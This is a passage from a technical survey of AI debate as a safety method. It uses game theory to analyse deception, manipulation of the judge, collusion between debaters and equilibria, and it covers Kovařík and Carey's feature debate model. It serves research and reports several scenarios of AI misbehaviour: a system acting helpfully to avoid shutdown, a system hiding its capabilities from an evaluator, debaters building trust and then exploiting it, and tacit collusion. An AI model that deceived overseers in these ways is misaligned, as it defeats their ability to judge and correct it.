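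The assumption can also remove equilibria. *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) describes one such equilibrium in a similar card game, where the speaker always says "high" and the guesser always believes it. The guesser loses nothing by doing so, because a third of the cards are high and no other guess would do better. So making the judge a player changes how Pfeffer and Gal's scheme classifies a debater's influence, but the result depends on how the judge responds to the debaters, which has to be settled before solving the game.

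The patterns are still useful for finding where someone has a reason to distort information. *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2011) considers an intelligence agency that may contain two traitors. The patterns identify which members could have reason to misreport and which facts they might falsify, without requiring exact payoffs. In the paper's two-stage employment game, one pattern corresponds to a bad worker who works hard at first and later exploits the resulting reputation. A debater who faces the same judge many times could similarly argue honestly until the judge trusts it, and then use that trust to win with a false answer.

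### Intention and deception

A control incentive says that an agent could gain by influencing a variable, but people usually reserve the word "deception" for something done on purpose. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise definitions for structural causal games that rely only on behaviour:

- An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition was false.
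- An agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome gives it sufficient reason to choose its policy over an alternative. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be just as willing to choose the alternative.
- One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it.

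Their example is a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. The defender earns 2 for not being attacked, and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender.

In equilibrium, the defender always defends, and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak defender earns 2 by defending, but only 1 if it honestly retreats and is attacked. The attacker falsely believes that the weak defender is strong, because the attacker holds back as it would if it had seen that the defender was strong. If the attacker were certain to hold back anyway, the weak defender would prefer to retreat, so the defender intends to prevent the attack, and all the conditions for deception are met.

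Applying these definitions to debate requires treating the judge as a decision-maker, because beliefs are inferred from decisions. Suppose Alice wins with a false answer. If she argued for it in good faith, and would have argued differently had she known it was false, she did not deceive the judge. This could happen with an obfuscated argument. If her policy is to argue for whatever is most persuasive, regardless of the truth, she does not believe her answer in the behavioural sense, so she counts as deceiving the judge if she also intended the verdict.

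Deception and manipulation can also occur separately. A debater who uses flattery to win with a true answer manipulates the judge without deceiving them about that answer. If a debater instead wins with a false answer by presenting real evidence selectively, they may deceive the judge but not manipulate them.

The 2022 paper on deception in games defines an incentive to deceive without referring to beliefs or intentions. An agent has this incentive if it has an incentive to influence another agent's decision that would disappear if the other agent could see a certain fact, and if the other agent behaves differently from how it would on seeing that fact. In the paper's example, an AI system may or may not share human goals. It always acts helpfully to avoid being switched off, so the human never switches it off, but a human who could see its goals would do so half the time. The corresponding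 check in debate compares the judge's verdict with the one they would give if they could see the true answer. This check is practical only for questions whose answers the experimenter already knows.

In 2024, Ward and colleagues tested whether a system intends an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome and observing whether the system changes its behaviour. They told GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit, kept trying when the user said "apple", and stopped hinting when the user mentioned bananas unprompted. An experimenter could similarly tell a debater that the judge has already decided in its favour and see whether it stops misleading the judge.

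The test can give strange results, though. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. A debater might likewise change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to the guaranteed verdict.

### Path-specific objectives

If a designer can identify an unwanted path, they can try to stop rewarding the agent for using it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for what they call delicate variables. These are variables, such as a person's political beliefs, that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. The method has four steps:

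1. Draw the causal graph and choose the delicate variable Z.
2. Remove the arrows through which the agent's action can affect Z.
3. Choose a baseline for Z, such as the value it would have had under a default action.
4. Score each possible action by the utility it would earn if Z took its baseline value, and train the agent to maximise this score.

The baseline must not depend on what the agent actually does, or the control incentive returns. Ideally, the designer simulates how Z would develop under a trustworthy default policy. More crudely, the designer can assume a rule for how Z normally changes or hold Z at its current value.

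In a small demonstration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path for a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still there, so that path is worth nothing to it, and it takes the long path for a reward of 1. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path, so it responds to the person's position even though it has no incentive to change it.

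In debate, the delicate variable would be B. In the invented example above, the method scores Alice's statements as though the judge were in an ordinary state. Solid evidence still scores 0.6, but the show of authority drops from 0.7 to 0.3, so Alice now prefers the evidence. A rough way to score statements like this would be to have someone rewrite each one in a neutral style and give it to a rested judge who has not seen the original. Selective evidence would keep its full score, because its effect does not pass through B.

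Sahbane and colleagues found in 2023 that the choice of variable matters. They tested path-specific objectives by removing the arrow from one player's decision to the other's. This worked in the war game, where the defender learned to be honest because it still earned something for choosing the action that suited its type. In their second game, a speaker knows a number from 0 to 2 and earns a reward only through a listener's bet on it. The speaker usually gains when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it can earn more from a particular wrong bet. Removing the arrow meant that nothing the speaker did affected its reward, so it learned nothing. Debaters likewise earn rewards only through the verdict, so removing all their influence on it would leave them no reason to argue.

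Sahbane and colleagues also tried shielding, which checks each improved policy for deception and keeps it only if it passes. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. However, each game had only one round, the other player's policy was fixed, and the program checked every possible situation. The check also requires knowing whether the proposition in question is true, so in debate it is limited to training questions with known answers.

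### What the method requires of a model of the judge

To remove the incentive to manipulate, a designer needs a correct model of B and of everything connected to it. If the graph includes fatigue but leaves out fear, the debater can still gain by frightening the judge. Fatigue may also affect what evidence the judge absorbs, in which case the graph needs an arrow from B to E. A designer who left out that arrow would mistake an influence that passed through fatigue and then evidence for one that passed through evidence alone.

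The score is also hard to measure, because it requires the verdict that would follow from the evidence in one statement and the state of mind produced by another. Farquhar and colleagues warn that experiments generally cannot identify such effects when they unfold over several steps, although simulations can under further assumptions. They also note that psychological states are hard to observe. An AI judge may be easier to study, since an experimenter can rerun it from the same starting point with different statements, but rerunning it does not show which of its internal changes count as evidence and which as mood.

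One alternative is to train a model of an uninfluenced judge and reward debaters according to its predictions. Everitt and colleagues suggest similarly rewarding recommendation systems for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original preferences. The system then has a control incentive on the predicted clicks but not on the user's actual opinions. A debater rewarded this way would have an incentive to exploit any mistakes in the model of the judge.

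Removing the incentive does not prevent accidental harm either. Farquhar and colleagues simulated recommendations to users who become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, but even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. Similarly, a debater with no incentive to tire the judge may still do so by making a long, honest argument.

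The designer must decide which influences on the judge are improper, and trust is a difficult case. A judge who catches Alice misquoting a source should trust her less. Computing the training score with the judge's trust held at its baseline removes Alice's reward for seeming authoritative, but it also removes part of the penalty for being caught misquoting.

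## Equilibria of the debate game and the role given to the judge

Whether a debater benefits from misleading the judge depends on what the opponent does and how the judge responds to both debaters. An equilibrium analysis covers these together. The simplest version leaves out the arguments and models only which answer each debater will choose.

### Choosing an answer

Suppose a question has one true answer and one false one, and both debaters know which is which. Each picks an answer without seeing the other's choice. If they agree, both get 0. If they disagree, they debate, and the judge sides with the true answer with probability p. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, so a debater who defends the truth against a falsehood expects p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1. Alice's expected payoffs are:

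| | Bob picks the true answer | Bob picks the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice picks the true answer** | 0 | 2p − 1 |
| **Alice picks the false answer** | 1 − 2p | 0 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice gets 2p − 1 more from the true answer than from the false one. Giving the true answer is therefore her dominant strategy when p is above 1/2, and giving the false one is dominant when p is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2 she is indifferent.

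The threshold is a calculation for this simplified game, but the setup comes from *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, which separates an answering phase from an argumentation phase. After both debaters have answered, they argue in a zero-sum game in which each hears everything the other says. All Nash equilibria of such a game give the same expected payoff, so debaters who will argue optimally know in advance the expected payoff of each pair of answers. If the order of speaking is random, the answering phase reduces to a symmetric table like the one above. So p is the judge's accuracy after both sides have argued as well as they can, which may differ from the judge's accuracy in ordinary debates.

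When the judge's accuracy p is 0.51, both debaters always give the true answer, and when it is 0.49, both always give the false one. In either case they agree, so the judge has nothing to decide. The judge's accuracy matters only because it determines what would happen if one debater switched answers.

If one debater is assigned the true answer and the other the false one, the judge picks the wrong answer with probability 1 − p, whatever the debaters would have preferred to say. A judge with p = 0.6 errs in 40% of assigned debates but would never receive a false answer from debaters who choose freely. A judge with p = 0.4 errs in 60% of assigned debates and would always receive false answers from debaters who choose freely. An experiment with assigned sides can therefore estimate p, but it does not directly measure the error rate of the 2018 game. This comparison assumes that p is the same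 for every question, and a fuller model of the judge's errors would have to let it vary.

Most questions have many false answers, and whether mutual truth is an equilibrium depends on the most persuasive one. If the truth beats every false answer more than half the time, mutual truth is the only equilibrium. Truth may no longer be dominant, though, because against an opponent who gives a weak false answer, another false answer might win more often than the truth does. If even one false answer beats the truth more than half the time, mutual truth is not an equilibrium.

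### Three ways to model the judge

In the game above, the judge is a chance node. Each possible transcript has a fixed probability of leading to each verdict, so the judge responds to what the debaters say but not to their strategies. This model suits an AI judge that no longer learns, or a person who doesn't consider why the debaters say what they say.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* recommends treating the judge as a parameter of the game instead. The judge, J, determines which answers are legal, what the debaters may say next, when the debate ends, which fact the judge checks, and how the debaters are rewarded. The state of the world and the true answer don't depend on J. Each judge thus defines a separate game, and a designer can compare these games. In each game, the judge can still be a chance node. Treating the judge as a parameter is useful for studying how far p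 can fall before falsehood wins.

The judge can also be a player who is rewarded for correct verdicts. This judge anticipates the debaters' strategies and discounts what they say accordingly, but making the judge a player also introduces equilibria in which the debate is useless. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not itself lower the sender's payoff and the listener cannot check it, as in Antos and Pfeffer's card game. There is always an equilibrium in which such messages have no connection with the truth and the judge ignores them.

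When the debaters are assigned sides, cheap talk has no better equilibrium. They care only about winning, so once the judge's way of responding is fixed, they face the same zero-sum game whichever answer is true. That game has a single value, so Alice wins equally often whether she is right or wrong. When the debaters choose their answers freely and the judge is unbiased, cheap talk gives p = 1/2. Both debaters telling the truth is then an equilibrium, but so is every other combination of answers. Both results follow in a few steps from the zero-sum reward.

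### Sceptical judges and competing parties

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information when the decision-maker can verify their evidence. They found that a strategically sophisticated decision-maker who is well informed about the relevant variables and what the parties want may not need competition.

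If Alice reports only two successes from the ten trials in the earlier drug example, a sceptical judge assumes that the other eight were failures, which would put the probability that the drug works below one in a thousand. Each further success she reports raises that probability, so she has reason to report them all. The judge then learns the full record without hearing from Bob, but only if the judge knows that there were ten trials, that Alice has all the results, and which conclusion she favours.

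Milgrom and Roberts found that, in general, competition is not enough for a decision-maker who lacks this knowledge or sophistication, but that it can reduce or even remove the need for either if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Debate makes the debaters' interests opposed by design. In the drug example, every success helps Alice and every failure helps Bob, so between them they report all ten trials, and a judge who naively counts what they report reaches the right conclusion. Bob must still know about the failures and have room to report them.

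### How the debaters' policies depend on the judge

Hammond and colleagues use a mechanised graph to show how an agent's policy depends on the rest of the game. In this graph, each node has an extra parent, called its mechanism. A chance node's mechanism holds the probabilities, a utility node's holds the payoffs, and a decision node's is the agent's decision rule. Arrows between mechanisms show what an agent takes into account when choosing its rule, while ordinary information links show what it observes when applying the rule.

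In a debate where each debater makes one statement, let Θ_J be the judge's decision procedure and Π¹ and Π² the rules that Alice and Bob follow. An arrow from Θ_J to Π¹ means that Alice's best rule may depend on how the judge decides. The main part of the test for an arrow from a mechanism to Π¹ is whether changing that mechanism could still affect Alice's utility when her statement and what she knew when making it are held fixed. Changing Θ_J could, because it can change the verdict and so her reward.

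The test also gives arrows from Π² to Π¹ and from Π¹ to Π² when applied to the other mechanisms. These arrows form a loop because each debater needs to anticipate the other. The test gives no arrow from Bob's reward rule to Π¹, because if Alice knows how Bob will argue, his reward makes no further difference to her.

The three roles of the judge correspond to three treatments of Θ_J. If the judge is a chance node, Θ_J has one fixed value. If the judge is a parameter, the designer changes Θ_J and solves the game again. If the judge is a player, a decision rule Π_J replaces Θ_J, with arrows from the debaters' rules to Π_J because the judge adapts to them. This mapping applies the method of Hammond and colleagues to debate, which they do not discuss.

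Because of the arrow from Θ_J, it also matters whether the judge changes before or after training. Suppose p falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in the answer game. If this happens before training, both debaters learn to give the false answer. If it happens afterward, both keep giving the true answer, and because they agree, the weaker judge has no dispute to decide. Testing trained debaters with a weaker judge would therefore not show what training with that judge would have produced.

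### Replies to moves that never happen

In a Nash equilibrium, a player's plan may contain poor replies to moves that the opponent never makes. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with two warehouse robots. One fulfils orders and can move slowly or quickly, but moving quickly risks breaking something. The other tidies up. It sees how the order robot moves and can then patrol to repair any damage, although it may get in the way. In one Nash equilibrium, the order robot moves quickly and the tidying robot would patrol in either case. Its plan to patrol after a slow move is a threat that it would have no reason to carry out, because nothing would need repair and its payoff would be 5 if it patrolled and 6 if it didn't.

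A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because it requires the players to be in equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that they could solve on its own. In a debate, one would find it by working out the best last statement for every possible transcript, then the best second-to-last statement given how the debate would end, and so on back to the opening answers.

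Because debate is zero-sum, an empty threat cannot change what either debater expects to win in equilibrium, but it can change what happens after an unexpected move. If both debaters always give the true answer, they never argue. This is a Nash equilibrium as long as Bob can hold Alice to at most a 50% chance of winning if she lies. Subgame perfection is stricter. It requires Bob to have the best possible refutation of every lie Alice might tell, which is what the judge would want if she gave a false answer. The value of p in the answer game assumes subgame perfection.

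The mechanised graph also shows this difference. Under Nash equilibrium, an arrow runs from the mechanism that generates questions to each debater's rule, because a debater loses nothing by having a bad policy for questions that nobody will ask. This arrow disappears under subgame perfection.

### Debaters with different beliefs about the judge

So far both debaters have known the judge's decision procedure. Hammond and colleagues assume that agents know all the parameters of a game. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption. It starts from a diagram of the true game, then adds a diagram of the game each agent thinks it is playing, a diagram of what each agent thinks the others believe, and so on.

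In one example, a human evaluates an AI system. The human can see how capable the system is and wants to know whether it reports this honestly. The system mistakenly believes that the human can't see its capabilities and that the human is testing whether they are dangerously high. In the true game, the system would do best to report honestly, because the human deploys only honest systems. In the game the system believes it is playing, one equilibrium is to always report low capabilities. A highly capable system following that strategy would hide its abilities, and the human would see this and refuse to deploy it. That outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of either game.

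Foxabbott and colleagues prove that Nash equilibria exist in their framework under some assumptions, but argue that these equilibria often describe behaviour poorly when agents' beliefs conflict. They suggest cutting off the hierarchy of beliefs at some depth, finding best responses at the deepest level, and using those to find best responses at each level above until every agent in the true game has a policy.

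The same thing can happen in the answer game. If Alice believes that p is 0.6 and Bob believes it is 0.4, she gives the true answer and he gives the false one. If they both believed the same one of these values, they would give the same answer. Each has a dominant strategy, so neither has to consider the other's beliefs when choosing an answer. Those beliefs do matter during the argument. For example, Alice may respond too late to an emotional appeal because she wrongly assumed that Bob thought this judge was immune to such appeals.

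### Rules for choosing a winner

A judge who is a player could also commit to a decision rule before the debate. When one player commits first and the others respond, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies which rule a judge should choose. In its model, each debater is assigned a side and can make only arguments that the facts allow. The rule gives each side's probability of winning for every pair of arguments.

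In the main example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage rises have more often accompanied higher or lower productivity. There were 40 rises in 200 historical periods. One economist can cite 32 of them and the other only 8, but the politician doesn't know which economist is which and has time to check just four examples from each. Both can supply four valid examples, so the politician learns nothing from the fact that they do.

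The solution is for the politician to ask for something irrelevant to wages, such as examples from countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more examples to choose from is more likely to have one that fits.

A more systematic rule randomly marks some sets of four examples as preferred for each economist, with each possible set having a probability of about 0.0045 of being marked. A preferred set beats any set that isn't preferred, and random choices made in advance decide between two preferred sets. The side with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets of four and has about 162 preferred sets on average, while the side with 8 can form 70 and usually has none that are preferred. Heckett and Conitzer show that such a rule can pick the right side at least 99.99% of the time if the economists know each other's options.

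If the economists don't know each other's options, the politician can rank all possible submissions at random, publish the ranking, and favour whichever submission ranks higher. The average error of such rules is the wrong side's share of all available submissions. With the numbers above, this is 70 in 36,030, or about 0.2%. No rule can do much better in general when options are private, but when they are known, the error can fall far faster as the right side's advantage grows.

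Deciding some cases by coin flip can reduce the judge's error. In one small game, a rule that does this has an error of 5%, while every rule that always names a definite winner has an error of at least 5.6%. Giving the right side more arguments can increase the error. Suppose each side holds one move from rock-paper-scissors, and the right side's move always beats its opponent's. The judge can then avoid all errors. If the right side may instead choose any of the three moves, it no longer knows what its opponent holds, and the error is at least one in six. Deciding whether a game has an error-free rule is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large game.

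These rules detect which side has more arguments available. In the wage example, that side is the true one by construction, but a false answer with more supporting examples would win under the same rules. The results also assume that the judge can commit to any rule. In a debate with several turns, the judge sees only the exchange that took place and can't reward a debater for how it would have replied to something else. The politician's rule, written out in full, is a table of roughly 65 million rows by 65 million columns, so the debaters may not find their best response to it.

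### More than two debaters

In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) assumes a naive judge and varies the number of debaters. The debaters all know which of two answers is true and announce their answers in turn, each hearing the earlier ones. If they all agree, the judge must accept their answer. Otherwise, each debater presents one piece of evidence per round for its own answer. Each piece adds 1 to the judge's score for that answer, or 1 + λ if the answer is true. The judge starts with an initial leaning, adds these scores to it, and chooses the answer with the higher total, without considering that the debaters selected their evidence.

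One of the debaters who gave the chosen answer, picked at random, wins. Each debater also has a slight preference about whether the judge ends up right. There are enough rounds to overcome the judge's initial leaning, and both λ and the slight preference are small. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, all the debaters give the same answer, but which answer it is can depend on whether their number is even or odd:

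| | Even number of debaters | Odd number of debaters |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth is easier to support, and debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong** | All give the true answer | All give the false answer |
| **Truth is harder to support, and debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right** | All give the false answer | All give the true answer |

When two debaters disagree, each answer gets one piece of evidence per round, so λ determines the outcome. If truth is easier to support, this is the answer game with p = 1, where the true answer wins any disagreement and both debaters therefore choose it.

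When three debaters disagree, one answer has a majority, and the majority's extra evidence outweighs λ. If the first two disagree, the third decides who wins and shares the victory with one other debater either way. It therefore gives the false answer, because it slightly prefers a wrong verdict. The second debater can foresee this and does best to give the false answer whatever the first one said, so the first gives it too. If the debaters instead slightly prefer a correct verdict, all three give the true answer, even when it is harder to support.

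With two debaters, the outcome in Sornwanee's model depends on whether truth is easier to support than falsehood. The result for odd numbers of debaters is a reason for caution about adding a third to break ties, but it assumes that each debater can predict exactly how the later ones will act on a very small preference.

### Collusion

The zero-sum reward gives each debater a reason to expose the other. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* warns that without a zero-sum reward, debaters may tacitly agree not to expose each other, for instance if both lose reward when a debate is inconclusive.

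A small change to the answer game can make mutual falsehood an equilibrium. Suppose that both debaters receive c whenever they agree, and that the payoffs for disagreement stay the same. If both are giving the false answer and the judge is right with probability p, a debater who switches to the truth gives up c and receives 2p − 1 in expectation. With p = 0.7, switching yields 0.4, so mutual falsehood is an equilibrium for any c above 0.4. Mutual truth remains an equilibrium, but a judge who is right 70% of the time no longer guarantees that the debaters will reach it.

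Debaters may also share an interest that the training reward leaves out. If each gains an extra s whenever the judge accepts a false answer, then with p = 0.7, both giving false answers becomes an equilibrium once s exceeds about 0.57. Making the training reward zero-sum does not rule this out, because a trained system may pursue something other than its reward.

As possible countermeasures, the same paper suggests testing whether the debate has improved the judge's performance on an exam about the subject, and holding a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly. It cautions that the second debate may be harder to judge than the original.

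### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

At an equilibrium, no debater can gain by changing strategy alone. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how learners could reach one through repeated play. It measures their progress by regret, which is how much more a player would have earned over all the rounds so far by following some simple alternative. The alternative is playing the single best action every time for external regret, and replacing one particular action with another wherever it occurred for internal regret.

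If both players keep their external regret low, their record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which neither player would gain by committing in advance to a single action. If they keep their internal regret low, it approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by switching even after learning its assigned action. Both are weaker than Nash equilibrium in general, but in a two-player zero-sum game, each player's average behaviour in a coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium strategy. These guarantees apply to play averaged over all rounds, so the policy at the end of training may still be changing.

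The difficulty in debate is the number of possible statements. There are N = 2ⁿ statements of n bits, and standard methods need to consider each one. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the learner has an oracle, a procedure that returns the best response to the opponent's past play. They cite an earlier result that an exact oracle is not enough, because an efficient learner's regret can still grow with √N. An exact best responder is predictable, which an opponent can exploit, and adding random noise to the payoffs before finding the best response solves this problem.

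With noise, external regret after T rounds grows as √(T log N). For 100-bit statements, √N is about 10¹⁵ but log N is only about 69, so a learner would need around 7,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, to bring its average regret down to 0.1. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that keeps internal and external regret low at the same time.

A proof-of-concept experiment tested two ways of adding noise to debates between language models, and the outcome improved over the baselines in certain scenarios. Unlike an oracle, a language model asked for its best argument may miss the best response, and the guarantees don't cover that case.

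The answer game also suggests that debaters may have trouble learning to give the true answer. With p = 0.55, a debater giving the true answer gains only 0.1 per disagreement on average, while the payoff of each debate is 1 or −1. It takes about 400 disagreements for the average gain to be two standard errors above zero. The value of p also changes as the debaters learn to argue. If they learn to defend falsehoods before they learn to refute them, p may start below 1/2 and both may settle on the false answer. They would then stop disagreeing and get no more practice at the refutations that could have raised p above 1/2.

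## When the winning answer is true: the feature debate model

The answer game above takes p, the judge's accuracy after both sides have argued, as given. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey also model the arguments that lead to the verdict, so one can calculate which answer wins on a particular question and how far it is from the truth. Their main model, feature debate, grew out of an experiment in the 2018 debate paper.

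### The 2018 pixel experiment

Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. They first trained it to recognise digits from randomly chosen nonzero pixels (pixels that are part of the pen stroke). It was right 59.4% of the time when trained on six pixels and 48.2% when trained on four.

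Two debaters then saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing nonzero pixels until the judge had six or four pixels. The debater whose digit the judge rated as more likely won. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the debater arguing for the wrong digit could choose pixels that made a 4 look like a 9. Both chose their moves with a search program that tried 10,000 continuations per move, so the experiment tested something close to optimal play rather than what a system would learn in training.

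For each image, the liar could try all nine wrong digits, and the honest debater lost if any of them won. The honest debater still won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge's top choice was wrong, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Much of the honest debater's advantage therefore came from making the liar commit to one digit.

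Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably an artefact of the rules. The easiest way to refute an 8 is to show a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels.

### The debate game

Kovařík and Carey first define debate in general terms. Chance selects a world w from a probability distribution π, and both debaters see w and the question. They choose their answers simultaneously, as in the answer game, then take turns making arguments until the debate ends. After one check, such as verifying a single claimed fact, the judge divides a zero-sum reward between the debaters. The outcome is the answer given by the debater who receives more.

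The debate error is the distance between the outcome and the true answer. For a yes-or-no question it could be 0 or 1. If the question is which restaurant to visit, it could be how dissatisfied the diner would be with the winning choice.

A debate is ε-truth-promoting in a world if optimal play there can never lead to an error above ε. It is ε-truth-promoting without qualification if this holds in every possible world. This standard is strict, because a debate can fail it because of a single world that almost never occurs. A weaker version, truth promotion in expectation, requires only that the average error be at most ε.

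### The rules of feature debate

Feature debate replaces the pixels with an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question is what value a function f of these features takes, which is also between 0 and 1. For instance, f could be 1 if a picture shows a cat and 0 if not. The debate lasts N rounds, and in each round each debater reveals one new feature, so the judge sees 2N features. A random draw decides who speaks first.

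Debaters can make only true statements. Kovařík and Carey justify this by noting that lying about a feature is a losing move if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check that feature and penalise the liar.

The judge knows π and updates on each feature correctly, but does not allow for the fact that the debaters chose which features to reveal. The judge's final belief, f̂, is the average value of f over all worlds that match the revealed features:

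f̂ = E[f | revealed features]

Alice's payoff = |f̂ − Bob's answer| − |f̂ − Alice's answer|

Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's, so each debater wants the judge's belief to end up close to their own answer and far from the other's.

### Which answers are optimal

The debater with the higher answer tries to raise the judge's belief, and the other tries to lower it. Let L be the final belief under best play when the debater with the lower answer speaks second, and H the final belief when the debater with the higher answer does. The second speaker can react to everything the first has revealed, so speaking second is never a disadvantage, and therefore L is at most H.

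Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those between L and H. Their proof relies on a formula that fails for some answers outside this interval, but the result is correct, and there is a shorter way to reach it. The random draw makes the final belief equally likely to be L or H. The average distance from an answer to L and H is (H − L)/2 if the answer lies between them. If it lies outside, the average is larger by exactly the answer's distance from the interval. The (H − L)/2 terms cancel in the payoff, which leaves:

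Alice's expected payoff = Bob's distance from the interval − Alice's distance from the interval

Suppose the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If Alice answers 0.5 and Bob answers 0.9, she expects to gain 0.3. She cannot change Bob's distance from the interval, so answering inside it is a dominant strategy.

The true value of f affects this formula only through the features that the debaters can reveal, which determine L and H. Because every answer in the interval is optimal, the largest possible error is the distance from the true value to the farther end.

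### How many rounds are enough

If f depends on at most N features, an N-round debate gives the true answer. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, after which the judge knows f exactly and nothing the opponent reveals can change that. L and H then both equal the truth.

With fewer rounds, some questions put a much heavier burden on one side. In an invented example, a machine works only if all ten of its parts work, and each part works with probability 1/2. All ten do work, but the debate lasts only five rounds. Alice argues that the machine works and can show five working parts, while Bob uses his turns on irrelevant features. Because five parts remain unseen, the judge ends up believing that the machine works with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03, although the true answer is 1. Both debaters can foresee this, so they will answer 0.03 from the start.

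This failure is serious but rare. If any part is broken, Bob can show it and the judge learns that the answer is 0. Only one world in 1,024 has ten working parts, so the average error is about 0.001.

Kovařík and Carey show that leaving even one feature unseen can produce an error of 1, the largest possible. In the machine example, one unseen part gives an error of 1/2, but the error grows if that part is less likely to work. If each part works with probability 0.01, the judge's final estimate is 0.01 when the truth is 1, an error of 0.99. The error reaches exactly 1 only if the features take a value to which the judge assigns probability zero.

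The average error is also large for exclusive-or questions, which ask whether an odd number of the relevant features equal 1. Suppose there are three features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the debate has two rounds. If Alice reveals two features, the third is still equally likely to make the total odd or even, and Bob will not reveal it for her. The judge therefore stays at the starting estimate of 1/2, which becomes the only optimal answer. Since the truth is always 0 or 1, the error is 1/2 in every world, the same as before the debate.

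If features equal to 1 are rare, an exclusive-or question makes the judge's belief swing instead. Suppose each of three features is 1 with probability 0.05, but here all three are 1, so the true answer is 1. The judge initially gives that answer a probability of 0.136. Seeing the first feature raises the probability to 0.905, because the judge expects the other two to be 0. The second feature lowers it to 0.05, and the third raises it to 1.

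### Distracting evidence

Some true statements look damaging until someone adds a second fact. A report of liver damage in a patient taking a new drug counts against the drug, but much less if the patient already had hepatitis.

Kovařík and Carey represent this with pairs of features. If the first feature in a pair equals 1, the answer becomes 0 unless the second also equals 1. Both values are so unlikely that neither affects the judge's initial belief. When Bob reveals the first feature, the judge's belief drops to 0, and Alice has to use a turn to reveal the second. She could reveal it before Bob reveals the first, but this would also take a turn.

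Suppose Alice needs two statements to establish her answer, Bob has two such distractions, and the debate lasts three rounds. Alice needs four turns, two to make her case and two to answer Bob, but she has only three. In a stronger version of the construction, Alice needs several replies to explain away a single statement by Bob, so he can use up her turns with few of his own.

### The advantage of speaking last

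In a one-round debate about the three rare features above, the result depends mostly on who speaks second. If Alice wants a high belief and speaks second, she can ensure that the judge has seen exactly one relevant feature, so the belief ends at 0.905. If Bob speaks second and Alice has revealed a relevant feature, he reveals another and the belief falls to 0.05, so she does better to reveal nothing relevant and leave it at 0.136. The optimal answers therefore run from 0.136 to 0.905, and if the debaters choose the two ends of this range, whoever speaks second gains about 0.77.

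In general, when both answers are optimal, the second speaker's expected payoff equals the distance between them. The true answer is always at least (H − L)/2 from one end of the interval. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if reversing the speaking order changes the debaters' payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. This test is useful because it doesn't require knowing the true answer.

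However, this test can miss large errors. In the machine example and the exclusive-or question with evenly balanced features, L and H are equal, so order has no effect, yet the errors are large. Real debates may also favour the first speaker, whose framing can anchor the judge, and this could hide an advantage to the second speaker.

The pixel experiment fits the heuristic, since the version with the larger order effect was also less accurate. With six pixels and a liar who did not have to commit to a digit, the honest debater won 67.4% of the time when speaking first and 81.5% when speaking second. When the liar had to commit, the figures were 87.4% and 90.4%.

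### When evidence adds up

Feature debate works better when each piece of evidence bears on the answer separately, like the replies of different people to a survey. Let X be an unknown fact that is either true or false. Suppose that, once X is known, learning one feature doesn't help predict the others. The question is how likely X is to be true, given all the features.

Bayes' rule then becomes addition. The judge starts with the logarithm of the odds on X, and each revealed feature adds the logarithm of how many times more likely that feature is if X is true than if X is false. One debater reveals the N strongest features for X, the other reveals the N strongest against it, and their order makes no difference. L and H are therefore the same, and there is a single optimal answer.

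In an invented example, the question is how likely a drug is to work, and the odds start even. Two observations support the drug: one is 8 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, and the other is 4 times as likely. Eight observations count against it, each twice as likely if the drug doesn't work. In base-2 logarithms, the evidence totals 3 + 2 = 5 units for the drug and 8 units against it.

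| Rounds | Units revealed for | Units revealed against | Final odds | Winning answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
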